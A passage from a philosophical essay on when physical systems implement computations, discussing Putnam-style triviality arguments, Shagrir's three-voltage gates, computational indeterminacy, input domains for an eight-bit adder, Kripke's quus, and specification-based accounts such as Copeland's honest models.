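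His argument depends heavily on that last step, which he does not spell out. The labels work for one run. But in the exchanging automaton, resetting the right half has to change what the left half does next, and labelling the border between them does not make this happen. Neighbouring pieces of rock do exchange heat and vibration, but nothing guarantees that these effects keep every combination of values distinct. If we guarantee it by having each region record the state of all the others, we return to Chalmers's system that triples in size. Sprevak's construction makes a good case that ordinary objects match the *trace* of any combinatorial-state automaton, but a weaker case that they implement the whole automaton.

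Sprevak's complaint that separate regions are unnecessary is more convincing. A system could store different components as signals of different frequencies in the same place. Early computers used mercury delay lines, in which pulses carrying different values travelled through the same mercury and differed only in their timing. Modern computers move data between memory locations and keep track of it with pointers. Chalmers had already raised pointers, and suggested saying that the computer implements a more complicated automaton with fixed memory locations, then relating that automaton to the intended one by mathematics alone.

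If two components can be independent without occupying separate regions, their independence needs another explanation. Sprevak thinks Chalmers's basic idea is right but lacks this explanation. He proposes looking at what the physical features represent, which moves him towards the semantic account.

Sprevak also disputes Chalmers's claim that a theory of combinatorial-state automata covers every other kind of computing machine. A Turing machine has a head, which controls the computation, and a tape, which holds the data. Both become entries in one long list when the machine is translated into a combinatorial-state automaton, so a physical Turing machine is no longer required to keep control and data apart. We could add the distinction back, but other designs would need other additions. This objection concerns how general the account is and does not help show that a rock computes.

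### Two computations in one set of gates

Shagrir grants that rocks do not implement complex combinatorial-state automata. He asks whether a system that does implement one must implement only that one, and he answers with some unusual gates. Call a voltage low if it is under 2.5 volts, medium if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. Two of his gates, P and S, work as follows:

| Inputs (in either order) | Output of P | Output of S |
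|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, medium | medium | low |
| low, high | medium | low |
| medium, medium | medium | medium |
| medium, high | medium | medium |
| high, high | high | high |

If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, both gates compute AND. If we count only low as 0, and medium and high as 1, S still computes AND but P computes OR. A chain of gates in the order S, P, S, P therefore computes four ANDs under the first grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second. Larger arrangements would each implement two different complex automata with equal numbers of gates.

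Swapping the 0s and 1s on an ordinary gate also turns AND into OR, but the swap applies to every gate at once, while Shagrir's two schemes change some gates and leave others alone. Each scheme divides one continuous quantity at one threshold, so neither relies on Putnam's scattered groupings. Both satisfy the counterfactual condition because the table covers all the inputs.

Chalmers had already accepted that one system can implement several automata. A powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds, he says, in which case we should attribute each mind to the system paired with a particular automaton. He doesn't think this makes implementation trivial, since a complex automaton will still fit only a small fraction of physical systems. Shagrir thinks the consequences are more serious. If S receives two medium voltages, it computes 0 AND 0 under one scheme and 1 AND 1 under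 the other. A brain built from such gates might implement the same mind twice, in different states, so that one copy experiences a red ball and the other a blue one.

Scheutz proposes that we first choose a physical theory, such as circuit theory, and then find the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure in that theory's terms. For P, this is a three-valued gate. Shagrir accepts the description but replies that anything that implements the three-valued gate also implements AND and OR. If only the most detailed automaton counted for having a mind, a woman would no longer count as having one if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

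In the four-place notation, P implements AND over all pairs of voltages under one scheme and OR over the same inputs under the other. Testing more inputs cannot decide between the two, because they differ only in the scheme, *L*.

### The robust mapping account

The robust mapping account, the main recent rival to Chalmers's theory, focuses on the labelling scheme. Its central condition, which excluded the warming rock and the clock, is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the computation as its label does. Anderson and Piccinini call this *physical-computational equivalence* in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*.

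A small change to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a warming rock shows what the condition adds to a causal account. The rock is excluded under the causal account only because the sun heats it. Suppose we insulate the rock and put a reliable heater inside, so that each temperature leads to the next by the rock's own mechanism. The causal objection then no longer applies, at least while the heater runs, because we have in effect built a clock.

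Physical-computational equivalence still excludes the heated rock. If the rock goes through four steps labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, and all four are equally likely beforehand, its temperature gives two bits of information about the position in the run, but the label gives only one. Causal conditions govern how one physical state leads to another, and equivalence also limits which states may share a label. It should exclude the paper strip as well. The strips P and CCP are both labelled "locked" in the two-state automaton, but reading the strip also reveals whether a person has gone through.

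Kersten's (2026) review of Anderson and Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation* explains how they grade computational descriptions. A *weak* description maps physical states onto computational ones and matches each computational transition with a lawful physical change. A *robust* description also satisfies physical-computational equivalence, which they require for implementation. A *strong* description meets the further condition that an agent can use the system for computing. They classify a construction modelled on Chalmers's as weak.

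The account also rules out the milder thesis that every object computes something. Causal accounts imply this thesis because everything has some causal structure, and Chalmers and Shagrir both accept that a rock implements a one-state automaton. Anderson and Piccinini say that their condition excludes even this. *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems* (Anderson and Piccinini 2017) had argued earlier that such modest claims do little more than note a causal resemblance between physical processes and the most primitive computing processes.

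It is less clear how strictly we can apply the condition to real hardware. The charge in a common type of memory chip leaks away between refreshes, so a cell's exact voltage can reveal how recently the chip refreshed it. The label 1 omits this timing information. An engineer would ignore it, but defenders of the account need a principled reason to ignore it while still taking the rock's temperature into account.

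Shagrir's gate P is another hard case. If P's output is low, both inputs must have been low, but under the AND scheme the label 0 is consistent with three pairs of inputs. Applied strictly, the condition seems to imply that P is a three-valued gate and computes neither AND nor OR. Yet Anderson and Piccinini also hold that a robust implementation of one computation may contain robust implementations of simpler ones, and that a physical system need not have a unique computational description.

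Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, questions whether we need a general test of this kind. The same pile is one deck and fifty-two cards, and with odd enough concepts we could probably count it as many other things. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial, because anyone who asks "how many?" has already said what to count. He suggests that computational descriptions may work the same way, so that many can be true of a system while only some answer a scientist's question. In a reply published with his commentary, Anderson and Piccinini agree that counts are objective relative to a way of dividing things up. They object that the labels used in triviality arguments are arbitrary and capture nothing about a system's physical structure or dynamics. This objection applies to Putnam's rock but not to Shagrir's two thresholds, which both mark real differences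 in how his gates behave.

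## How the function computed depends on the inputs considered

Shagrir's gate P computes AND or OR depending on which voltages we count as 1. What a gate computes can also depend on which inputs we consider, even if we label the voltages the same way. XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so it differs from OR only when both inputs are 1. If a gate never receives that pair, OR and XOR both fit everything it does.

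In the four-place notation, relabelling changes *L* and leaving out inputs changes *D*. Either change can let one object compute several functions, but testing more inputs helps only when the ambiguity comes from leaving inputs out. Putting a 1 on both wires of a gate shows whether it is OR or XOR, but further tests can't show whether P is AND or OR, because that depends on the labelling.

### Changing the labels

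Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, distinguish the physical inputs and outputs an engineer measures from the labels she gives them. A *grounding function* is a list of a system's physical inputs and the corresponding physical outputs. A system is *multiply specifiable* if two labelling schemes that use the same symbols turn this list into tables that disagree about the output for some input. An AND gate is multiply specifiable, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns its table into that of an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two functions the gate computes.

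This result is much milder than Putnam's, because the grounding function is a scientific hypothesis that measurement can refute, and only the symbols are open to choice. Swapping the symbols also leaves some functions unchanged. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and it still does after a swap. Functions like this are called *self-dual*. Of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of *n* inputs (functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1), only 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual. That is 4 out of 16 for two inputs, but only one in 65,536 for five. Fresco and colleagues infer that indeterminacy becomes more common as Boolean functions take more inputs. However, their calculation treats every function as equally likely, and the functions found in engineered and evolved systems are not a random sample.

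With three voltage levels, we also have to decide which levels belong together. Shagrir describes a second gate, Q, which works like this:

| Inputs (in either order) | Output of Q | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
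| medium, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | medium | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Q is an XOR gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. Suppose we feed the same two inputs to P and Q and write P's output followed by Q's. If medium counts as 0, P computes AND and Q computes XOR, so together they add two binary digits. For example, two high inputs make P high and Q medium, which we read as 10, the binary numeral for 2. If medium counts as 1, both gates compute OR, and we read the same outputs as 11.

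In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir call the indeterminacy that comes from regrouping voltages *functional*, because regrouping changes the abstract structure of the gate. They call the indeterminacy that comes from swapping 0 and 1 *interpretative*, because the groups stay the same and only their meaning changes. Regrouping can change even a self-dual function, which swapping 0 and 1 leaves unchanged. For example, a gate with one input might emit high when it receives low or medium, and medium when it receives high. It computes NOT if medium counts as 0, but always outputs 1 if medium counts as 1.

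We can reinterpret continuous quantities too. If a box receives 1 volt and 2 volts and emits 3 volts, it seems to add. But if we read each voltage as a power of 2, the inputs are 2 and 4, the output is 8, and the box multiplies. Similarly, a slide rule adds lengths, but because its markings are logarithmic, the user reads off a product. Fresco and colleagues think a neuron in the locust's visual system can also be read as either adding or multiplying. They answer the objection that the box "really" only adds by distinguishing accumulating voltages from adding numbers.

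Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by identifying a gate's computation with its full physical behaviour. On Joe Dewhurst's version, the computation depends on the particular voltages, which has the odd result that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version keeps the three-way table but ignores the particular voltages. Shagrir objects that this still separates machines we would want to class together. An adder built from P and Q does the same job in the same way as one built from ordinary two-level gates, but their full tables differ. In his view, which grouping counts depends on what the voltages represent.

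Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that researchers can choose between computational descriptions with the methods they already use to confirm physical hypotheses. This may work for a part of a larger system, where researchers can observe more than the part's own inputs and outputs, but it seems unlikely to help with a gate on its own.

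### Leaving out inputs

A grounding function is a list, and somebody has to decide which inputs to put on it. Now keep the labels fixed and vary the list. A Boolean function of *n* inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible combinations. If we consider only *k* of these combinations, the gate's behaviour fixes *k* outputs, and each of the others could be 0 or 1. The number of functions that fit is therefore

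2^(2^n − k).

For an OR gate with two inputs, the count goes as follows:

| *k* | Inputs considered | Functions that fit | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16 | all of them |
| 1 | (0,0) | 8 | all that output 0 for (0,0) |
| 2 | (0,0), (0,1) | 4 | OR, XOR, "copy the second input", "second but not first" |
| 3 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | 2 | OR, XOR |
| 4 | all four | 1 | OR |

Each extra input we consider halves the number of candidate functions, and our choice of inputs determines which ones remain. If the two wires always carry the same value, the gate receives only (0,0) and (1,1), and four functions fit: AND, OR, "copy the first input" and "copy the second input".

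A device with ten binary inputs and one binary output has 1,024 possible input combinations. If someone has tested 1,000 of them, 2^24, or about 16.8 million, functions still fit the results. A sensible researcher would ignore most of these as absurd, but more than one plausible function can remain. Two-input OR and XOR, for example, are both ordinary functions, and they differ only when both inputs are 1.

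Leaving out inputs can also hide a choice of labels. Suppose Q receives only low and high voltages. Its output is then medium only when both inputs are high. An engineer who never sends that pair never has to decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1, and her records fit both XOR and OR.

The table illustrates a simple logical point. Let out(*p*) be the physical output for the physical input *p*. A system matches the function *f* over *D* under the labelling *L* when

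*L*(out(*p*)) = *f*(*L*(*p*)) for every *p* in *D*.

With the labelling fixed, a system that matches a function on every input in *D* also matches it on every input in any subset of *D*. Shrinking the domain therefore never rules out a function that fitted before, and it usually allows others to fit. The same is true of automata. If the domain contains a single sequence of inputs, the system has to match only one trace, which is why Putnam's method works so easily for a single run.

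Shrinking the domain can remove a computation in one case. Some accounts might also require the inputs in *D* to bring about every formal state of the computation. On such an account, a locked turnstile that receives only pushes does not implement the turnstile automaton over the domain of pushes, because it never unlocks, but it does implement it over a domain that includes coins. Chalmers's counterfactual condition does not produce this exception, because it covers the unlocked state whether or not anyone inserts a coin, which in effect rules out choosing a small domain.

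### Does an eight-bit adder add?

An eight-bit adder receives two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns a third in the same range. If the sum is 256 or more, the adder drops the highest binary digit, which subtracts 256. So 100 and 100 give 200, but 200 and 100 give 44. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 256.

There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If the first number is 0, all 256 choices of the second keep the sum below 256. If the first is 1, then 255 choices do, and so on down to a single choice when the first is 255. The adder therefore returns the true sum for

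256 + 255 + … + 1 = 32,896

pairs, or just over half.

Whether it computes addition depends on *D*. It does over those 32,896 pairs, but over all 65,536 it computes addition modulo 256 instead. Over the smaller domain, it also fits addition modulo 256, as the subset principle implies, and "capped" addition, which returns 255 whenever the true sum is larger. Image-editing software often uses capped addition so that brightening a white pixel doesn't turn it black. If we allow any function with outputs from 0 to 255, 256^32,640 functions fit, because each of the 32,640 omitted pairs could have any of 256 values.

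An engineer who says the chip adds is correct, as long as her programs keep their numbers small. She leaves *D* unstated because her colleagues know what it is.

Which inputs an adder adds correctly also depends on how we read its wires. Programmers often use the same eight digits for numbers from −128 to 127, by subtracting 256 from any value above 127. The hardware doesn't change, but 200 now stands for −56, so the answer of 44 for −56 + 100 is correct. However, 100 + 100 now comes out as −56. With these labels, the adder returns the true sum for 49,152 pairs, exactly three quarters of them. Many adders also have a ninth output wire for the dropped digit. If we include that wire in the output and return to the original labels, 0 to 255, the adder adds every pair correctly, because the largest possible sum, 510, fits into nine binary digits.

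### Kripke's quus

The adder gives a definite output for every pair of numbers up to 255, and each output can be tested. It cannot receive a pair such as 300 and 500, although addition is defined for infinitely many such pairs. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a famous argument on this difference between the machine and the function in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and he defines a function called *quus*:

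*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

A sceptic suggests that this person has always meant quus by "plus", so she ought to answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic agrees that the sum is 125. He wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition, since all her past answers fit both functions.

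The natural reply is that she would have said 125 if anybody had asked. This answers the original example, just as one more test would distinguish OR from XOR. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Kripke's next step, where the sceptic redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add, and to differ only for larger ones. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them, although both functions are defined for them.

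Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) describes from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for inputs less than an enormous number *N* and zero otherwise. He suggests making *N* a power of ten safely greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. That isn't quite big enough, since such a number may have only about a hundred digits and encryption software routinely multiplies longer ones. But if *N* has more *digits* than there are particles, no machine will ever read it in full, and no machine's behavior will distinguish multiplying from nultiplying.

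For a function of two binary inputs, four tests, one for each combination of values, leave only one candidate. When a function has infinitely many possible inputs, any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many candidates, and so does a complete list of everything a finite machine can do.

Still, the argument concerns only functions whose domain is larger than the machine's. It raises no doubt about what the adder does with its 65,536 pairs, because two functions that differ only for numbers above 255 are the same function over those pairs. The quus argument therefore challenges the claim that a pocket calculator, or a child, computes addition without qualification, but not the claim that the adder computes addition modulo 256 over these inputs.

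### Idealisation

Many of these people appeal to what the machine would do if it were less limited. Simon Blackburn, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, compares a person's ability to add with a glass's fragility. We can't get the glass to Alpha Centauri, but we can still say that it would break if struck there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion now.

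Kripke objects that idealisation is circular, because there are many ways to make a machine bigger and we can choose the right one only if we already know which function it is supposed to compute. The adder supports his objection. Its usual design has eight identical stages, each of which adds two digits and passes a carry to the next. If we extended it by adding more stages, 300 and 500 would give 800. If we let it receive longer numbers but kept the output at eight digits, the same inputs would give 32. Both machines are larger versions of the original, and the first seems the obvious extension only if we already think that the adder is for adding.

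Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, propose avoiding this problem by abstracting instead of idealising. We idealise a person's memory when we pretend that it has a size it lacks, and there are many sizes and kinds to choose from. We abstract from her memory when we leave its size out of the description, which we can do in only one way. They suggest abstracting from whatever is irrelevant to a person's competence with a word, and they expect psychologists to be able to find out what is irrelevant without first assuming what the word means.

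The proposal depends mostly on this expectation. We should ignore the adder's width as a limitation if the adder is for ordinary addition, but the width is essential if the adder is for arithmetic modulo 256. It is hard to see how an engineer could decide which features are irrelevant without assuming which function the adder computes. Psychologists have more evidence, such as how people explain and correct their own answers, so the proposal may work better for people than for chips.

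### Malfunction

Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property of an object, since an object malfunctions only *as an implementation of* some program. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. It answers a different reply, that a machine which gives a wrong answer has malfunctioned and we should consider only what it does when it is working properly. A calculator that stops giving products above a certain size is faulty if it is a multiplier but works properly if it is a nultiplier. Burgess adds that, strictly, we must also specify how the object is construed as an implementation, which *L* does in the four-place notation.

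The philosopher Jared Warren has tried to define normal conditions without mentioning any function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a situation as normal when nothing inside or outside a person interferes with her general thinking, as drunkenness or exhaustion would. On his account, she means addition if she has a stable disposition to give sums in the great majority of normal situations. The equivalent for a chip would be its behaviour at a steady voltage and a moderate temperature.

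This seems a good way to exclude noise. If a chip produces random digits only when it overheats, we can disregard them without deciding what the chip computes. But the adder's answer of 44 for 200 and 100 is not noise, because the chip gives it every time in ideal conditions. Whether it is an error depends on the function we had in mind. The encyclopedia makes a similar objection about people. Someone who means something else by "plus" could reliably give sums, and so be reliably wrong.

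Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, is more optimistic. He takes the charge to be that there is no noncircular way to say that a physical system realises a particular function with an infinite domain. He argues that the standard account of computing a function can escape this charge with a "very minor and natural elaboration". Any elaboration must specify what a machine would do with inputs it cannot take in, without naming the function. How plausible such an elaboration is depends a good deal on the machine.

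Consider a device that adds two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. It has to remember only whether to carry a 1, so it needs two states. There are four possible pairs of digits, so its table has eight rules, which we can test in a minute. It needs more time to add longer numbers, but no new parts. We can therefore describe addition for numbers of every length, without using the word "addition", by saying that the device would go on applying the same eight rules. Multiplication is harder to describe this way because, as Kripke explained in his lecture, no finite automaton can multiply. An idealised multiplier needs ever more memory, so we also have to say what kind of memory it would have and how it would use it.

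Kripke's sceptic can still reply that the device will wear out one day, and that wearing out at that moment is part of its program. This position is much less attractive than the original one, because a two-state device can't count its own steps, so nothing in its eight rules corresponds to the change. The sceptic has to treat rust and broken wires as part of the computation. Nothing in physics forbids this, and Kripke is right that calling the change a breakdown is a choice. But we make the same choice when we say that a planet follows an ellipse until something hits it.

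### Simplicity and design

Perhaps addition is the right interpretation because it is simpler than quus. David Lewis thought adding is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". James Shaw has defended a version of this view that relies on our ordinary ideas of regularity, without Lewis's metaphysics. Boghossian doubts that naturalness, which philosophers introduced to explain similarity and laws of nature, makes sense for mathematical functions at all.

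Even if simplicity rules out millions of absurd candidate functions, it will not decide between the few that people argue about and that matter to engineers. Any reasonable measure of simplicity will rank quus, a function invented by a philosopher, below addition. But addition modulo 256 and capped addition are not strange functions, and the chip's outputs match both of them and ordinary addition over the 32,896 pairs whose sums are at most 255. Similarly, OR and XOR are both ordinary functions, and they differ only when both inputs are 1.

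In practice, people determine which function a machine computes by finding out what its designers intended. A chip's data sheet, for example, identifies it as an eight-bit adder and specifies the range of its inputs and what happens when a sum needs a ninth digit. Burgess suggests that we rarely notice the problem because people designed the computers we deal with. A theory of computation can reasonably assume that engineers mean something by their words. A sceptic could ask what the designers meant by "addition", but that is a problem about language in general.

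The more serious limitation is that design is a fact about the chip's history, and two physically identical chips could have different histories. If design decides what a chip computes, one of them might be an adder and the other a device for arithmetic modulo 256. That is easier to accept for chips than for brains, which have "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult", as Daniel Dennett puts it in a line quoted by Fresco and colleagues. Without a data sheet, something else has to determine what a brain region computes, including which inputs count.

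## Replies that fix a specification before the mapping

Putnam chose his labels to fit what the rock had already done. Several philosophers and computer scientists have replied by asking for a *specification*, a statement of the inputs, the outputs and the required steps between them, made before anyone looks for a mapping. An adder's data sheet, for example, exists before the chip runs.

### Copeland's honest models

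In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) holds that to compute is to execute an algorithm. His specification describes an architecture (a machine's parts and the basic operations they support) and an algorithm that the architecture can run. A labelling scheme picks out which parts of a physical object carry labels and gives a method for finding each part's label at any time. If the specification is true of the object under those labels, the object and the labels together are a *model* of the specification.

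This is still too permissive, because the wall that matches a recorded run of WordStar is also a model. Copeland objected that the recorded computer does all the computing. Scheutz lists two other faults that Copeland found. The labels cover only the period of the record, and they don't support claims about what a real computer would have done if, for example, the user had pressed a different key.

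Copeland therefore requires the model to be *honest*. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, quote the resulting definition: an entity computes a function *f* if and only if some labelling scheme makes it an honest model of a specification whose algorithm takes arguments of *f* as inputs and delivers values of *f* as outputs. A model is honest if nobody fitted the labels to the run after it happened and the interpretation makes the "appropriate counterfactuals" about the machine's behaviour true. A laptop running WordStar passes because its makers settled what the voltages meant before they sold it, and pressing a different key would have produced a different letter.

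Copeland thought either requirement would rule out the problem cases. But Chalmers's clock and dial seem to meet both. We can write out their labels the day before, and resetting the dial produces the sequence the automaton requires.

Scheutz treats a wall's surface as the place where an automaton's inputs arrive and its interior as the place where the automaton's states are. Whatever the surface is doing in the third interval counts as the third letter of the input, and whatever the interior does next counts as the state the automaton should enter. He argues that the labels are not assigned after the fact, because the method works for every possible string of letters. The labelling covers only the string that arrives, so he considers the counterfactual requirement "vacuously satisfied".

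Copeland could resist both claims. The recipe exists in advance, but nobody could use it to enter a letter, because no surface condition is a B until we label it as one. The counterfactual requirement is vacuous only if the wall's defender may choose a domain with a single string in it. But Copeland's word "appropriate" doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't specify which inputs the counterfactuals must cover. Scheutz's wall shows that restricting the inputs cannot block triviality by itself, since a smaller domain only makes a match easier.

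Campbell and Yang's counterexample is the solar system. Copeland had challenged anyone who thinks that it computes the laws of motion to describe its architecture and algorithm. Campbell and Yang lay rulers along each axis of space and divide them into bars that count as 0 or 1. Three rulers on each of two axes represent the Earth's position as six digits, such as 110000, and more rulers do the same for the other bodies, their speeds and their masses. The architecture is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by fixed rules, and the algorithm is a set of rules that turns each string of digits into the next. Astronomers can predict orbits, so the labels are not assigned after the fact. If God moved the planets, they would still obey the laws of motion, so the counterfactuals also hold.

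This construction matches the automaton only approximately at best. The Earth travels about 30 kilometres a second. Suppose it is moving along the ruler, the bars are 1,000 kilometres wide and each step lasts a second. If the Earth is 10 kilometres from the end of a bar, it will cross into the next one, and if it is 500 kilometres away, it won't. The digits are the same in both cases, but the automaton's rule allows only one next step. Changing the width of the bars changes where this happens but doesn't prevent it. Chip designers avoid the problem by leaving a gap between low and high voltages and building gates that push voltages away from it.

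Even if we overlook the gap, Campbell and Yang's conclusion is much milder than Putnam's. They think that every deterministic system computes *some* function, and that we should accept this. They prefer a simpler account without honesty or architectures, on which a system computes *f* if it would reliably turn each input in a set *I* into the right output. This definition explicitly includes an input domain, *I*.

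### Starting from the physics

Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that no account based on matching physical states to formal ones can overcome Putnam's theorem. He replaces "computation" and "implementation" with the single notion of the *realisation of a function*, which he develops out of physical theories. For example, circuit theory describes a gate in terms of voltages and currents. An engineer can use it to work out which output voltage follows from which input voltages without mentioning 0s and 1s, and then ask which function the gate realises. Scheutz adds practical constraints to arrive at the notion of a "digital system", which covers only systems that people could use and possibly build.

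This order of work excludes Putnam's labels, since no physical theory treats the rock's conditions at 12:00, 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06 as one value of one quantity. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Paul Schweizer (2019) objects that circuit theory has no special status and that other descriptions of the same device will support other mappings. He is right, but an engineer who commits to circuit theory before measuring anything still gives up nearly all of Putnam's freedom to choose labels, even if a colleague could have chosen thermodynamics.

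Starting from inputs and outputs has drawbacks. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that anyone who answers Putnam by fixing the kinds of input and output states ends up a behaviourist, as Putnam himself had warned. Relatedly, the definition of implementation in Scheutz (2001), *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, does not distinguish the structures of *bisimilar* systems, which can match each other step for step whatever inputs arrive. For example, the plain turnstile is bisimilar to the one that tracks whether an odd or even number of people have gone through. A specification can avoid some of these problems by also listing the intermediate steps, as Copeland's does.

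### Preconditions

Programmers deal with restricted inputs every day. In a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare's work in 1969,

{*P*} *S* {*Q*}

means that if *P* is true before the program *S* runs, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. *P* is the *precondition* and *Q* the *postcondition*.

Binary search is a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeats. If someone runs it on the unsorted list 7, 2, 5 to find 7, it looks at 2, discards everything to the left because 7 is larger than 2, looks at 5, and reports that 7 is absent. The answer is wrong, but the program is correct. Its precondition is that the list is sorted, so the person who supplied the list made the mistake.

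Preconditions also answer Scheutz's worry about counterfactuals. He doubts that we can require a machine to behave properly in circumstances that don't arise, because even a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field. But a data sheet states operating conditions, such as a range of temperatures and supply voltages, alongside the range of numbers, so what the PC does in the magnetic field doesn't affect whether it meets its specification.

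But a precondition can also make a claim empty. Every program is correct relative to a precondition that no input satisfies, just as, on the simple mapping account, any rule is true of a state that the system never enters. For example, binary search counts as a correct program for translating French if its input must be a list that is both sorted and unsorted. Programmers avoid this because they or their customers decide on the precondition before judging the program. A customer who orders a search program will therefore reject one that works only on empty lists.

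### Computation relative to a labelling scheme

Unlike Copeland and Scheutz, who try to exclude the bad mappings, Curtis-Trudel allows them in *Computation in Context*. He is willing to grant that every sufficiently sophisticated physical system implements every computational model, but he denies that this makes implementation trivial. He defines implementation as a relation between a system, a computation and a labelling scheme. As on the simple mapping account, the system's transitions must match the computation's, but only under that labelling scheme.

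Curtis-Trudel takes his comparison with counting a pile of cards from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who is handed the pile and asked for its number can't start until he knows whether to count cards, packs or points in the game of skat, whereas someone who is handed a stone and asked for its weight already knows what to find out. Curtis-Trudel calls the many possible counts harmless, because the other counts answer different questions from the one asked.

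Putnam's proof similarly relies on an abundance of labellings. Its recipe produces one labelling for an automaton that runs ABA and a different one for an automaton that runs ABABA. The proof shows that every automaton has a labelling that fits it, but each labelling may still fit very few automata. Suppose a robot is about to cross an obstacle course. If it implements every path-finding algorithm, knowing this doesn't help us predict its route, and we can find an algorithm to match whichever route it takes afterwards. But under a single labelling it implements a particular algorithm, so we can use that algorithm to predict a particular route, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

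Curtis-Trudel thinks that evidence bears mostly on how a scheme groups physical states. Modern chips have two stable voltage levels, one near 0 volts and one around 2 or 3, so engineers have good reason to group voltages around those levels. Which group counts as 0 and which as 1 is closer to a convention, and some early electronic computers used the reverse of today's convention.

The abundance is harmless only if somebody can fix the scheme before the run and apply it to new cases. This condition brings back Copeland's ban on labels fitted afterwards. Curtis-Trudel says that given the ABA labelling of the rock, we can accurately predict that it will be in A next if it is in B now. But as Chrisley pointed out, we can't know which physical conditions count as A until the rock has reached them, so a person who has the labelling already knows how the run went. Counting cards is different, because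 anyone who understands "card" can count a pile she has never seen.

### Adding the inputs

Curtis-Trudel's relation has no separate place for the input domain. A similar omission is easy to miss in Frege's example because the pile of cards he hands over already supplies the region. Answering "How many cards are there?" requires a region as well as a concept, since there may be 52 cards on the table and 300 in the house.

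A labelling scheme does some of this work already. A voltage halfway between low and high has no label, so the scheme excludes it. But each wire of a gate can be high on its own, and excluding voltages one at a time won't exclude the case in which both are high. We could leave that combination unlabelled. Then two engineers who agreed about every voltage would be using different schemes merely because one of them had tested an extra pair of inputs. It is clearer to use the four-place notation and spell out what it requires:

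A physical system *S* implements a computation *C* over a set of inputs *D* under a labelling *L* if *S*'s transitions, labelled by *L*, match *C*'s for every input in *D*. This includes inputs that no one ever supplies.

For a machine with a memory, the members of *D* are sequences of inputs, and we must also specify the machine's starting state. The last clause makes this a counterfactual condition with a stated range, so someone who argues that the wall computes can't treat the one string that arrived as a sample of a larger domain.

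Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, set out a similar relation in the language of dynamical systems. They call a device a *constructed computer* if its designer knew in advance how its physical states would correspond to logical ones. Brains, ant colonies and single cells are *non-constructed*, so a scientist has to infer or impose the correspondence. An *encoding* φ takes each formal state *y* to a set of physical states, and no two of these sets overlap. The *decoding* runs the other way. If *f* is the physical evolution over some period and *g* is the computation's, they require that

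*f*(φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*y*)).

Every physical state that stands for *y* must evolve into one that stands for *g*(*y*). The earlier example of the Earth near the end of a bar fails this test.

They also sketch a proof that depends heavily on the choice of starting states. A universal computer takes a program *p* and some data *x*, and returns whatever *p* would return for *x*. Consider only the starting states in which *p* is a chess program, and read each of them as standing for *x* alone. Over these states, the universal computer implements the chess program. If we instead choose the starting states that contain a tax program, it implements the tax program. This is what happens when somebody opens an application on a laptop, although the result sounds like another triviality argument. Restricting the inputs is a good way to say what a machine is doing, provided that the machine itself does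 the computing.

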